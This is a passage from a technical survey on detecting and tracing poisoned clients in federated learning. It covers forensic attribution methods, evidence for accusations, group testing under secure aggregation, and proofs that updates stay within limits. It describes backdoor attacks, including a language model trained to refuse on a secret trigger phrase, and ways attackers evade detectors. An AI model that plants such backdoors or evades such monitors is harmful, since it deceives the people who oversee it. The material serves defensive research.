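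PeerReview therefore calls a computer "exposed" when there is proof that it broke the protocol and only "suspected" when it has not acknowledged a message. The other computers stop dealing with a suspected computer until it acknowledges the message, and then they withdraw the suspicion. Hospital 3 could likewise give its signed update to the other hospitals, which would forward it to the aggregator and refuse to continue until the aggregator acknowledged it. This would prevent the aggregator from ignoring hospital 3 indefinitely, but hospital 3 might still miss the round because PeerReview sets no deadline for an acknowledgement.

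A public board can settle the dispute in time if hospital 3 posts its message there directly, because everyone can see whether the message appeared before the deadline. If it did, the aggregator has to include it. Otherwise, the hospital has no claim to a place in that round, even if it can show that it tried. But a commitment on the board does not prove that hospital 3 also delivered the update itself. To prove that, the hospital could also post the update, encrypted so that only the aggregator can read it.

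Updates to large models may be too big to post on a board. Hospital 3 could instead send the encrypted update to a witness, which signs a receipt and forwards the file. This only helps if the witness is honest, so the consortium might use three witnesses and require receipts from two. A dishonest aggregator would then need help from at least two witnesses to make hospital 3's update disappear.

*FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, an earlier scheme in which the aggregator must announce on a public ledger which clients are online. This prevents the aggregator from telling some clients that others have dropped out while treating those others as present elsewhere. But if the aggregator leaves a hospital off the announcement, the hospital still cannot prove that it was online.

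FedPoP lets clients prove later that they helped train a model, without revealing their identities. In a prototype, producing this proof took about 0.06 seconds. İşler and colleagues assume that the aggregator follows the protocol, so the method does not help a client whose messages the aggregator discards.

### Signed participation in a hospital protocol

*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Rajabi and Toorani, 2026) includes signed participation messages in a protocol for hospitals that train on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The protocol hides each hospital's update behind masks that it shares with a few other hospitals, called its neighbours.

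When hospital 3 sends its masked update, it also signs an "included" message for each active neighbour, and the aggregator passes these on. The neighbours check the signatures and send back signed acknowledgements, also through the aggregator. A hospital must receive enough acknowledgements before it helps the aggregator remove the masks. In the test with 10 clients, each hospital needed acknowledgements from three of the five neighbours it had chosen.

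The exchange makes it harder for the aggregator to tell some hospitals that hospital 3 took part and others that it dropped out. If the aggregator succeeded, it could collect enough information to remove all of hospital 3's masks and read its update. But the exchange does not resolve the missing-message dispute, because the aggregator can discard hospital 3's update together with its "included" messages, and it never signs a receipt that hospital 3 could show to others.

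The signed messages name the sender and the recipient but not the round. If the hospitals used the same signing keys for several rounds, the aggregator could reuse old messages. Adding the round number would prevent this.

In another version of the protocol, each hospital also calculates a few check numbers from its update and sends them to an independent notary. The aggregator tells the notary which hospitals took part, and the notary adds up their check numbers. The hospitals then compare this total with the sum of updates that the aggregator released. Rajabi and Toorani acknowledge that the two still match if the aggregator leaves hospital 3 out of both the list and the sum. For future work, they propose that the aggregator sign receipts for the hospitals to pass to the notary, which could then draw up its own list. However, the aggregator could still refuse to give hospital 3 a receipt.

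If the comparison fails, the hospitals reject the round, but they do not know whom to blame, so the protocol does not offer identifiable abort. The aggregator may have released a false sum, or a hospital may have sent the notary a false check number to make an honest aggregator look guilty.

The participation messages add little data. Rajabi and Toorani simulated 100 rounds with 10 clients. The version with signatures and other safeguards against a dishonest aggregator exchanged about 4 per cent more protocol data than the basic version, and adding the notary to it nearly doubled the amount. They did not simulate any cheating, so their results measure how much data the safeguards add, not how well they work. The protocol is not meant to stop poisoned updates.

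### Evidence for each accusation

The evidence in the table is reliable only if the parties have kept their signing keys secret and agree on whose key is whose. Anyone who steals hospital 3's key can produce evidence against the hospital that looks genuine.

| Accusation | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Who could forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client broke an explicit rule | Two signed updates for one round, or a signed update that exceeds an agreed limit | The aggregator, and others if the client used the board | Only someone with the client's key |
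| A client poisoned the model without breaking an explicit rule | The signed update, a link between it and the harm, and reasons to rule out unusual data or a fault | The aggregator has the update; the client has the data | The client can falsify its data; the aggregator can provoke a strange update by sending a distorted model |
| The aggregator published a false result | The signed models, the closed list of inputs and a non-zero residual | The clients have the models; an auditor also needs the inputs | A client that commits to one update and delivers another, if the aggregator does not check |
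| The aggregator ignored a client | Proof of delivery before the deadline, and a closed list without the client | The client, the board or the witnesses | Board operators or witnesses who help the client |
| A client and the aggregator colluded | Evidence against each of them, or private messages that show they worked together | Mostly the colluders | Either colluder can invent messages that the other did not sign |

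## Tracing a corrupted model to clients whose updates are visible

A signed record shows which update each hospital sent, but not which updates taught the model to label scans containing a white square as routine. If the aggregator can read the updates, it can calculate how far each one pushed the model towards that mistake. FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, does this after somebody has found an input that the finished model gets wrong and wants to know which clients caused the error.

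### How FLForensics scores a client

During training, the aggregator saves the global model and the clients' updates, by default every tenth round. These saved rounds are called checkpoints. Later, a radiologist reports an input x that the model mislabels. Here, x is a scan with the white square, and the wrong label y is "routine".

The method measures the error with a loss, ℓ(x, y; w), a number that is low when the model w confidently gives x the label y. A successful attack lowers this loss during training, so the aggregator needs to work out how much each client lowered it. The gradient, ∇ℓ, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter of the model rises. For a small step, multiplying the gradient by the step, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the approximate change in the loss:

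ℓ(x, y; w_{t+1}) − ℓ(x, y; w_t) ≈ ∇ℓ(x, y; w_t) · (w_{t+1} − w_t)

To isolate client i, Jia and colleagues treat its update, g_t(i), as if it were the only one in the round, which makes the step α_t · g_t(i). They add up the results over all the checkpoints in which the client took part, with a minus sign so that a falling loss gives a rising score. The total is the client's influence score:

s_i = −Σ α_t ∇ℓ(x, y; w_t) · g_t(i)

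An honest client can also have a high score. A hospital that treats mostly routine cases sends updates that make the model more likely to call any scan routine, including the one with the white square. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, s'_i, with the same formula and label but a different input, x', which does not contain the trigger and can be random noise. The hospital's updates push the model towards "routine" on both inputs, while the attacker's do so mainly on the scan with the square.

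In an example with two model parameters, one checkpoint and α = 1, the gradient is (−2, 0) for x and (0, −2) for x'. A malicious client that sends (1, 0) gets s = −(−2 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2 and s' = −(0 × 1 + (−2) × 0) = 0.

| Client | Update | s | s' | s'/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, with many routine scans | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest, with few routine scans | (−0.5, −0.5) | −1 | −1 | not needed |

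FLForensics next rescales the two scores so that neither dominates, then groups clients with similar pairs of scores using HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not require the number of groups in advance. It drops every group whose average s is not positive, which clears the third client in the table. For each remaining group, it divides the total of s' by the total of s. The threshold is the same ratio computed over all the remaining groups together, and any group at or below it counts as malicious. FLForensics applies the same test individually to clients that fit no group.

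If each client in the table forms its own group, the threshold is (0 + 2) / (2 + 1) = 2/3. The method therefore flags the malicious client, whose ratio is 0, but not the honest client, whose ratio is 2. The first score alone would have flagged both. In 13 of 15 tests by Jia and colleagues, a version of the method without the second score wrongly flagged between 10 and 16 per cent of the honest clients.

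### Why the threshold always produces a suspect

The threshold is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so the lowest ratio can never be above it. FLForensics therefore flags at least one client whenever at least one group has a positive average s, even if every client is honest.

Suppose the aggregator planted the backdoor by itself, and two honest clients have scores (1, 2) and (1.6, 2). Their ratios are 2 and 1.25, and the threshold is 4 / 2.6, or about 1.54. The method wrongly flags the second client.

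Jia and colleagues describe a preliminary check that would prevent this mistake. If every group's ratio lies between 0.2 and 5, the check treats x as an ordinary error rather than an attack target. In their test on 50 inputs of each type, it correctly classified 96 per cent of the attack targets and 98 per cent of the ordinary errors. In the example it would clear both clients, but it would also wrongly suggest that nobody had attacked the model. The hospitals should therefore test the aggregator by recomputing the aggregation before they search for a guilty client.

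### What the theorem assumes

Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a malicious client's s is at least as high as that of an honest client with few examples of the label y. Under the same conditions, they prove that the malicious client's gap, s' − s, is no larger than any honest client's.

The proof requires every client to take part in every checkpoint round. The loss must change linearly near the current model, and x' must be a real example of the label y, although most of the experiments use noise instead. The most demanding condition is that, at every checkpoint, each malicious update must lower the loss on x at least as much as any honest update does, and the loss on x' no more than any honest update does. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it requires malicious updates to differ from honest ones in exactly the way the scores measure. Jia and colleagues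 acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in practice.

The theorem also doesn't prove that the threshold separates malicious clients from honest ones. A corollary extends the result from gaps to ratios when both clients' first scores are positive, but it can fail if both second scores are negative. For example, a malicious client with scores (2, −1) has a ratio of −0.5, while an honest client with scores (1, −0.9) has a ratio of −0.9 and looks guiltier. The evidence for FLForensics therefore comes mainly from its experiments.

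### How well it worked in tests

The experiments used four image datasets and one collection of tweets. Four of the simulated federations had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The fifth, which classified pictures of fruit, had 40 clients, 8 of them malicious. Jia and colleagues tried three attacks on each:

- In the scaling attack, clients train on examples that contain a trigger and can then magnify their updates, although the default setting did not magnify them.
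- In "A little is enough", or ALIE, clients use the same triggers but calculate updates that stay within a plausible range.
- In the edge attack, clients mislabel unusual examples that need no trigger, such as unripe bananas labelled as cucumbers.

FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations. Across all 15, the published rates work out to 6 errors in 1,056 classifications of honest clients and 3 errors in 264 classifications of malicious ones. With 40 malicious clients out of 100, it missed 2 and flagged no honest clients. When the clients' data differed more than in the main tests, it missed 3 of 20 malicious clients and again flagged no honest ones. It did worse against an attack that alters training images but leaves their labels correct, where it found all the attackers but also flagged 5 of the 80 honest clients.

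It does not work against attacks that degrade the model on all inputs, because they have no special target for the two scores to distinguish.

The researchers also tested attackers who tried to avoid detection. The table gives results for the scaling attack on small colour photographs, with 20 malicious and 80 honest clients. Attack success is the share of target inputs that the model labelled as the attackers intended.

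| What the attackers did | Attack success | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked in every round | 68% | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked in each round with probability 0.5 | 55% | 2 | 1 |
| Attacked in each round with probability 0.2 | 20% | 7 | 1 |
| Attacked in every tenth round | 12% | 0 | 10 |
| Used a trigger of only 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 20 | 10 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that whatever hides attackers also weakens their attack. The table broadly supports this, but in one test a third of the attackers escaped and the attack still worked one time in five, which could do serious harm in a hospital. In the last row, where the attack failed completely, FLForensics cleared all 20 attackers and flagged 10 honest clients. A consortium that runs it on an error the attack didn't cause may therefore punish only innocent members.

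These tests do not include a client that behaves honestly in exactly the rounds that the aggregator saves. Such a client would leave no malicious update to score. To prevent this, the aggregator could hold each round's updates until all have arrived, and only then decide at random whether to save the round.

Saving more rounds improves accuracy but takes more storage. On the photograph task, the method found all the attackers with 10 checkpoints but also flagged 3 honest clients, and it made no mistakes with 50. The default of 150 checkpoints needed about 15 gigabytes for 100 clients, which is modest because the model is small. With the same number of clients and checkpoints, a model with a billion parameters, at four bytes each, would need about 60,000 gigabytes if clients sent full updates. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a paper on tracing poisoned code suggestions, notes that tracing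 methods for federated learning typically assume somebody stored this information during training.

### Consistency and sudden changes

Other methods look for suspicious clients during training, so they don't need to wait for a harmful error. FLDetector, from 2022, checks whether each client's updates are consistent from one round to the next. An honest client follows the same procedure on the same data, so its updates should change fairly smoothly, while invented updates may not. A client that poisons its data and then follows the training protocol can be just as consistent as an honest one, so Jia and colleagues argue that FLDetector cannot detect it.

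FLDetector classified 96 per cent of clients correctly when tested against the scaling attack on handwritten digits. Against ALIE on the same task, it flagged all 80 honest clients as malicious and cleared all 20 attackers. It had separated the two groups perfectly but reversed the labels, presumably because the attackers' calculated updates were steadier than the honest ones. Neil Gong, one of the researchers who ran these tests, had also worked on FLDetector, so the poor results are unlikely to be due to careless testing by a rival.

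*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares each client with other clients and with its own history. It examines four features of an update, including whether its numbers are positive or negative and the part that changes the model's final classifying layer. It also tracks each client's state with a Kalman filter, a standard technique for predicting a system's next state from past observations, and treats an abrupt departure from the predicted state as a sign of an attack. In tests where clients had different data, it detected about 97 per cent of malicious updates and wrongly flagged about 2.7 per cent of honest ones.

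FLTracer also estimates when an attack began, which would help a consortium choose which version of the model to restore. But if a hospital buys a new scanner or opens a children's ward, its updates may change as abruptly as an attacker's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they "sacrifice" such clients to keep poisoned data out. Losing a client matters far more to a group of ten hospitals than to a network of thousands of phones.

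Attackers can also learn which signals a detector measures. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) reports that hiding one sign of an effective backdoor can make another more visible. Its method, FedMAST, tracks several signs at once and adds up small changes across the rounds a client joins, which makes weak but persistent drift noticeable. Adding up these changes requires the client to take part more than once under the same identity.

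In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) describe an aggregator that compresses and decompresses each update, measures how much information is lost, and gives less weight to updates that respond to compression differently from most. It does not accuse any client of misconduct. With 9 malicious clients out of 25, this method produced the most accurate model in 7 of 18 settings and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the others. It assumes that most clients are honest and have similarly distributed data, and it does not address backdoors. Reducing an update's weight is a mild response that suits weak evidence, but a hospital with unusual data still loses some of its influence.

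### Looking inside the clients' models

An aggregator can also examine how a client's model reaches its answers. *SHERPA* (Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, 2024) uses SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. The aggregator gives the same sample inputs to every client's model and groups the explanations. If a client has swapped the labels of the digits 1 and 7, its explanation for "1" should resemble the other clients' explanations for "7". Each mismatch adds to the client's suspicion score, and the aggregator excludes clients whose scores exceed the average.

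Sandeepa and colleagues report detection accuracy of up to 98 per cent, even with 80 per cent of the clients poisoned. The explanations can also be shown as heat maps, which give an accused hospital more information to respond to than a distance between two long lists of numbers. But their method targets false labels, and a backdoored model may produce ordinary explanations unless one of the sample inputs contains the trigger. And because the cut-off is the average score, at least one client will exceed it whenever the scores differ, even if no one has cheated.

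*TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) starts from a single prediction, as FLForensics does, but follows it back through the model's neurons, its small computing units. It can divide a neuron's output among the clients because averaging mixes their models in known proportions. Suppose two clients with equal shares give a neuron the weights 1 and 3. The global weight is 2, so an input of 2 produces an output of 4. The first client contributed 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 of that output, and the second contributed 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3. TraceFL multiplies each contribution by the neuron's effect on the prediction, adds up each client's results across the network, counting later layers more heavily, and converts the totals into shares that sum to 1.

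TraceFL named the right client about 99 per cent of the time, in federations of up to 1,000 clients with 10 usually taking part in each round. In most of these tests, however, the model's prediction was correct, and an answer counted as right if the named client held data with the predicted label. These tests show whether TraceFL can identify clients that contributed to a prediction, which is useful for rewarding them but has little to do with finding misconduct. The tests on wrong predictions used ten clients, one of which had false labels. TraceFL found that client in 99.3 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier tool, FedDebug. TraceFL works only for models that choose from a fixed set of labels.

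*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It inserts selected layers from each client's model into the global model, measures how strongly the layers' output supports each token, and adds up the scores over the whole response. To limit computation, it uses only two layers in each of the last few blocks of the network.

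ProToken's main tests had six clients, two of which trained the model to refuse any request containing a secret phrase. When the model refused, ProToken identified one of those two in 98.6 per cent of cases on average, although results in individual rounds ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. Identifying either one counted as a success, so a random guess would have been right a third of the time. With 55 clients, 25 of them malicious, accuracy was 92 per cent for one model and 95 per cent for another, compared with about 45 per cent for guessing. The models were small, with at most about a billion parameters, and the published tests do not include attackers who try to mislead ProToken.

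TraceFL and ProToken both divide responsibility among the clients whose models were combined in a particular round. If a client planted a backdoor in round 50 and then left, every participant in round 200 would start from a model that already contained it. The shares would still sum to 1, and one of the remaining clients would have the largest. FLForensics is better suited to this case because it adds up evidence from many rounds.

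| Method | What it examines | What it needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLForensics | Influence on one error | Saved models and updates, and an input that the attack targeted | Failed or untargeted attacks; honest data that resemble the attack |
| FLDetector | Consistency between rounds | Each client's history | Poisoned data with honest training; steady malicious updates |
| FLTracer | Unusual features and sudden changes | Current updates and each client's history | Honest clients whose data change suddenly |
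| FedMAST | Several signs, added up over time | Repeated appearances under one identity | Clients that appear only once |
| SHERPA | Explanations of each client's model | Sample inputs | Triggers that the samples do not contain |
| TraceFL and ProToken | Contributions to one output | The clients' models from the round | Culprits absent from the round; outputs with no culprit |

### Why most of the accused may be innocent

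Even an accurate method can flag more honest clients than malicious ones if attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, and a method detects 95 per cent of malicious clients and wrongly flags 3 per cent of honest ones. These rates are close to FLTracer's averages. On average, the method flags 9.5 malicious clients and 29.7 honest ones, so only about 24 per cent of the clients it flags are malicious.

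Under the invented thresholds from the discussion of remedies (10 per cent for quarantine and 90 per cent for expulsion), the consortium could quarantine these clients but not expel them. At the same detection rate, expulsion would be justified only if the method wrongly flagged no more than about 0.1 per cent of honest clients. If FLForensics kept its overall error rates in a federation where 1 client in 100 is malicious, the share of accused clients who are guilty would rise to about 64 per cent. Jia and colleagues did not test such a small proportion of malicious clients, because they consider attacks by few clients ineffective.

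An accusation is more reliable among the ten hospitals. If exactly one of them is guilty, the same detection rate of 95 per cent and false-accusation rate of 3 per cent produce an average of 0.95 true and 0.27 false accusations, so an accused hospital has about a 78 per cent chance of being guilty. But this holds only if the hospitals already know that one of them is guilty. If the aggregator planted the backdoor, every accusation against a hospital is false.

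If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, about 9 malicious and 0.9 honest clients among the 1,000 would fail both tests, which would raise the probability that a client failing both is malicious to 91 per cent. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an honest hospital with unusual patients is unusual in every round and different methods may flag it for the same reason.

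Some honest data can have the same effect as an attack. Suppose hospital 7's scanner prints a small white square in the corner of every image, and nearly all of the hospital's patients are routine cases. A model trained on these scans may learn that the square means "routine". Hospital 7's updates would then have a large influence on the scan with the square and little on random noise, just like a malicious client's. FLForensics would flag the hospital, correctly identifying the source of the error but not whether anyone intended it.

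The hospitals can investigate such a case without treating it as misconduct. They could ask hospital 7 to let an independent inspector look at its scanner and a sample of its scans, and they could leave its updates out of the model in the meantime. If the scanner is the cause, hospital 7 can crop the images and rejoin.

### What happens when the aggregator alters the record

Like Jia and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues assume an honest aggregator. FLForensics reads the aggregator's files, so whoever controls them can influence the verdict.

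In the first example, the malicious client sent (1, 0) and the honest client with many routine scans sent (0.5, 1). Suppose the aggregator swaps the names on the two updates. Each score is attached to an update, so the honest client now has (2, 0) and the malicious one has (1, 2). The threshold is still 2/3, and the algorithm, working correctly, flags the honest client. Recomputing the model would not expose the swap, because the average of the two updates does not depend on who sent which.

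Signed updates prevent this because the honest client's signature does not match (1, 0). For the same reason, the aggregator cannot invent a harmful update and attribute it to an honest client.

Signatures do not stop the aggregator from choosing which genuine updates to keep. Suppose client A is malicious, client B is honest, and the gradients in two checkpoint rounds are the same as before. In round 10, A behaves normally and sends (0.5, 1), while B sends (1, 0). In round 20, A attacks with (1.5, 0) and B sends (0, 2).

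| Rounds in the file | A's scores and ratio | B's scores and ratio | Threshold | Client flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | (4, 2), ratio 0.5 | (2, 4), ratio 2 | 1 | A |
| 10 only | (1, 2), ratio 2 | (2, 0), ratio 0 | 2/3 | B |

If the aggregator deletes round 20, the method attributes the poisoning to the honest client, even though every remaining signature is valid. The hospitals can guard against this by publishing a commitment to every round's updates and recording which rounds the aggregator must keep. A missing checkpoint would then be evidence against the aggregator.

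The global models need the same protection, because FLForensics calculates its gradients from them. An aggregator that alters a saved model can change everyone's scores without changing any updates. The hospitals can detect this if they kept the signed hash of each model they received.

An accuser can also influence the outcome by choosing the inputs. They could try many versions of the random input x' and present the one that makes a particular hospital look guilty. The consortium could prevent this by generating x' from a public random number drawn after the complaint. It has less control over the reported error, x, because anybody may submit one, and Jia and colleagues leave deliberately crafted inputs to future work. It would be prudent to require several different errors that point to the same client.

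If the signed record is complete and the inputs are fixed, an outside auditor can repeat the calculation and should get the same scores. The scores are then transferable evidence that certain updates pushed the model towards the error. They do not rule out an innocent cause, or an aggregator that secretly helped the client choose its update.

The auditor must also be able to read every hospital's updates, which some hospitals will refuse on privacy grounds. Tracing without reading them is possible but can be slow. *UTrace* (2024) uses secure multi-party computation to search for the source of poisoned data. In its tests, the preparation alone took 374 hours if all parties followed the protocol, and 1,372 hours with protection against parties that did not.

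## Identifying clients when the aggregator cannot see their updates

Hospitals that refuse to show anyone their updates can still train together through secure aggregation, which gives the aggregator only the sum of the updates. The methods for tracing visible updates then don't work. *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) describes a basic conflict between aggregation rules that resist poisoning, which need the individual updates or statistics about them, and secure aggregation, which is designed to hide both.

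Researchers have tried two ways to avoid the conflict. The aggregator can test the summed updates of small groups of clients and identify the clients in groups that fail, or each client can prove that its hidden update obeys a rule.

### Why a bad sum points only to the group

Suppose three clients hold the updates 1, 1 and 7, and all sums wrap around at 100, as hours do at 12 on a clock. Clients 1 and 2 share the secret mask 20, clients 1 and 3 share 35, and clients 2 and 3 share 12. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

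| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | + 20 + 35 | 56 |
| 2 | 1 | − 20 + 12 | 93 (−7, wrapped around) |
| 3 | 7 | − 35 − 12 | 60 (−40, wrapped around) |

The messages add up to 209, which wraps around to 9, the correct sum of 1, 1 and 7. The masks cancel because each one is added once and subtracted once.

If honest training should have given a sum of 3, the aggregator knows that the actual sum of 9 is 6 too high, but not which client added the 6. If clients 1 and 3 had shared the mask 29 instead of 35, updates of 7, 1 and 1 would have produced the same three messages, and client 1 would be the culprit. Any other way of dividing the 9 among the three clients also fits some choice of masks. Signatures don't help, since they only prove that client 3 sent the message 60.

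The clients could reveal their masks after a bad round, but this would expose the honest updates along with the malicious one.

Real protocols work the same way on a larger scale. Each pair of clients agrees on a short secret and expands it into a separate mask for every parameter of the model. The clients also exchange encrypted pieces of their secrets, so the aggregator can still complete the sum if some clients disconnect.

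### Testing overlapping groups

In group testing, a laboratory that expects few infections mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture, so one negative result clears all of them. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to federated learning. The aggregator sorts the clients into overlapping groups, runs secure aggregation separately in each group and tests each group's sum for signs of poisoning.

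The smallest example has five clients and two groups. Group 1 contains clients 1, 2 and 4, and group 2 contains clients 2, 3 and 5. If only group 1 tests positive, the negative result for group 2 clears clients 2, 3 and 5. Clients 1 and 4 remain suspects, and the tests cannot distinguish between them because they belong to the same groups.

Adding a third group, with clients 1, 2 and 3, gives every client its own pattern of results:

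| Only malicious client | Group 1 (1, 2, 4) | Group 2 (2, 3, 5) | Group 3 (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| 2 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 3 | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| 4 | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| 5 | Negative | Positive | Negative |

The pattern of positive tests identifies the attacker if there is only one, but two attackers can together produce a pattern that points to an honest client. All three groups test positive if clients 1 and 5 are both malicious, just as they would if client 2 had acted alone. If each client independently has a 10 per cent chance of being malicious and the tests make no mistakes, the probability that client 2 is malicious after three positive results is about 80 per cent. Under the invented thresholds used earlier, that would justify quarantining client 2 but not expelling it.

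The third group also reduces privacy. If the aggregator subtracts the third sum from the first, the updates from clients 1 and 2 cancel out, leaving the difference between client 4's update and client 3's. With only two groups, every combination of the sums involves at least three clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that their method is as private as secure aggregation among r clients, where r is the smallest number of clients left in any combination of the group sums. In this example, the third group lowers r from 3 to 2.

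Test results can be wrong, so FedGT assumes that 5 per cent of them are when it calculates how likely each client is to be malicious. It estimates the number of attackers from the number of negative results. One version flags every client whose calculated likelihood exceeds a threshold, and another flags as many clients as there are estimated attackers.

The aggregator measures how well each group's model performs on 100 examples that the aggregator holds. It then clusters the groups using this performance and a summary of each model's last layer. It treats the best-performing cluster as clean and all the others as positive, so the test can never report that every group is contaminated. If every group does contain an attacker, the aggregator may clear some of the attackers.

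### What group testing achieved

In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight overlapping groups of four. This gave each client the privacy of secure aggregation among 4 clients instead of 15. In one test on small images, five malicious clients labelled photographs of horses as deer.

| Defence | Horses the model took for deer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 78% |
| FedGT, flagging by threshold | 5% | 77% |
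| FedGT, flagging the estimated number | 19% | 80% |
| Removing exactly the five attackers | 4% | 81% |

The threshold version of FedGT nearly eliminated the attack, but it had the lowest overall accuracy because it excluded honest clients. The simulated error rates imply about 2 misclassified clients out of 15 when three are malicious and 4 or 5 when five are, counting both missed attackers and honest clients flagged. FedGT can therefore protect a model well while providing poor evidence against the clients it flags.

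Accusations are less accurate when clients have unusual data. On photographs of skin lesions, with data that differed from client to client, 20 per cent of the group tests were wrong when attackers labelled melanomas as harmless moles. Even when no client was malicious, FedGT reduced the share of melanomas that the model misclassified as moles from 26 to 16 per cent, presumably because it excluded honest clients with extreme data. Xhemrishi and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it did improve the model, but the excluded clients had done nothing wrong.

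A larger test had 30 clients, six of them malicious, in 12 groups of six. Each client had the same privacy as under secure aggregation among six clients. With the threshold version of FedGT, the final model was nearly as good as if all the attackers had been removed, both when they mislabelled one class and when they mislabelled everything. These results don't show how many of the 30 clients FedGT classified correctly.

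In the experiments, the group test ran in only one round and roughly doubled that round's communication with 15 clients. A client can tell when the aggregator starts sorting clients into groups, so an attacker could train honestly for that round and resume the attack afterwards.

The hospitals' backdoor would also be hard to find this way, because a model that misjudges only scans with a white square will perform normally on 100 ordinary scans. But once the radiologist has reported the square, the aggregator can add it to the test scans and run the groups again.

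### Scoring clients over many rounds

Repeating the test with different groups can help distinguish honest clients from attackers. An honest client may share a group with an attacker in one round, but it will have other partners in the next, while an attacker worsens the results of every group it joins. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) tested this idea.

FedGT has been extended to many rounds and compared with a simpler scoring method, Quality Inference. The original version of Quality Inference compares successive rounds. If a round improves the model more than the previous one did, its participants each gain a point and those in the previous round each lose one. If a round doesn't improve the model, its participants each lose a point. The new version of Quality Inference instead compares overlapping groups, both within a round and between neighbouring rounds, and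 adds up each client's points.

The table gives results for 15 clients as F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of accused clients who are guilty with the share of guilty clients who are accused, and 1 is perfect. The malicious clients shifted all their labels by one.

| Data | Malicious clients | FedGT, best single round | FedGT, many rounds | Quality Inference, many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
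| Photographs, similar across clients | 5 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Photographs, different across clients | 5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Photographs, different across clients | 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Skin lesions, different across clients | 5 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

Repetition helped in every case, and the simple points system worked much better on non-IID data than FedGT's probability calculation. The third row is closest to the case against hospital 7, with one culprit among clients whose data differ. Accusing the culprit and one innocent client would score 0.67, so an average of 0.72 is not strong evidence. The results also varied widely from run to run.

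All these attackers damaged the model on every input. An attacker who planted a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact would lose no points unless the test data contained the trigger.

Changing the groups each round also weakens privacy, a problem that *Detect & Score* leaves open. Late in training, a client's model barely changes between rounds, so the aggregator can treat two rounds as one round with twice as many groups. With eight groups for 15 clients, two rounds give it 16 sums involving 15 unknown models. If the groupings differ enough, the aggregator could approximate every client's model. Using the same groups each time would avoid this, but it did not improve detection in the experiments.

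### Proving that a hidden update is within limits

Input proofs don't require small groups. The consortium agrees on a rule, such as a maximum length (norm) for every update, and each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its update complies.

An update of (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the limit is 6, the client commits to the update and proves that the squares of the committed numbers add up to no more than 36. The proof reveals neither the numbers nor the length. The client must also prove that its masked message contains the update it committed to. Otherwise it could commit to a small update and send a large one.

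A failed proof is better evidence than a high suspicion score. An honest client can calculate the length of its update before sending it and scale the update down if it is too long. A client that still submits an invalid proof has either broken a rule it could have checked or is running faulty software, and unusual patient data would not explain the failure in either case.

The protocols differ in who checks the proofs and what happens after a failure. RoFL (2021) combines secure aggregation with proofs that each update is within a norm limit. The aggregator checks every client's proof separately, so a failed proof identifies the client that sent it, but a faulty contribution can still stop the round. EIFFeL (2022) allows more general rules. Each client sends every other client a secret share of its whole update, and the clients help the aggregator check each update against the rules and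 leave out any that fail. Sending these shares requires a lot of communication.

ACORN (2023) reduced the communication needed for norm checks and came in two versions, one that aborts when it detects a bad update and another that identifies the cheaters and completes the sum without them. RiseFL (2024) reduced the clients' computation by checking random combinations of the parameters instead of every parameter. If a client multiplies each parameter of its update by an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1 and adds up the products, the square of the result equals, on average, the squared length of the update. Several such combinations therefore give a good estimate of the squared length. An update slightly over the limit may pass, but one far over it will almost certainly fail.

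A length limit doesn't restrict an update's direction. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes BPFL, a method that checks both. The aggregator trains a reference model on a small, clean dataset. Each client proves that its own model is close enough to the reference and points in a similar enough direction, and the aggregator rejects any client whose proof fails. An honest hospital that fails the direction test because its patients are unusual can't fix the problem by scaling, so failing that test is weaker evidence of misconduct than exceeding a length limit.

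BPFL's masks also protect less than those of ordinary secure aggregation. All the clients add the same secret vector to their models, so the aggregator can subtract one masked model from another to get the exact difference between the two clients' models. If any client leaks the vector, the aggregator can read every model. Nie and colleagues assume that the aggregator doesn't collude with malicious clients, which rules out such a leak, but the aggregator can still compute the differences without any client's help.

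### Proving a weight instead of passing a test

VFEFL, from Cai, Han and Meng (2025), in *VFEFL*, replaces the pass mark with a weight. Clients encrypt their models in such a way that the aggregator can decrypt only a weighted sum. As in BPFL, the aggregator publishes a baseline model, W₀, trained on clean data. A client with model W must prove that it has correctly calculated

y = (W · W₀) / (W · W)

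where the dot means multiplying two models entry by entry and adding up the results. If y is positive, it becomes the client's weight in the sum. If it is negative, the weight is zero.

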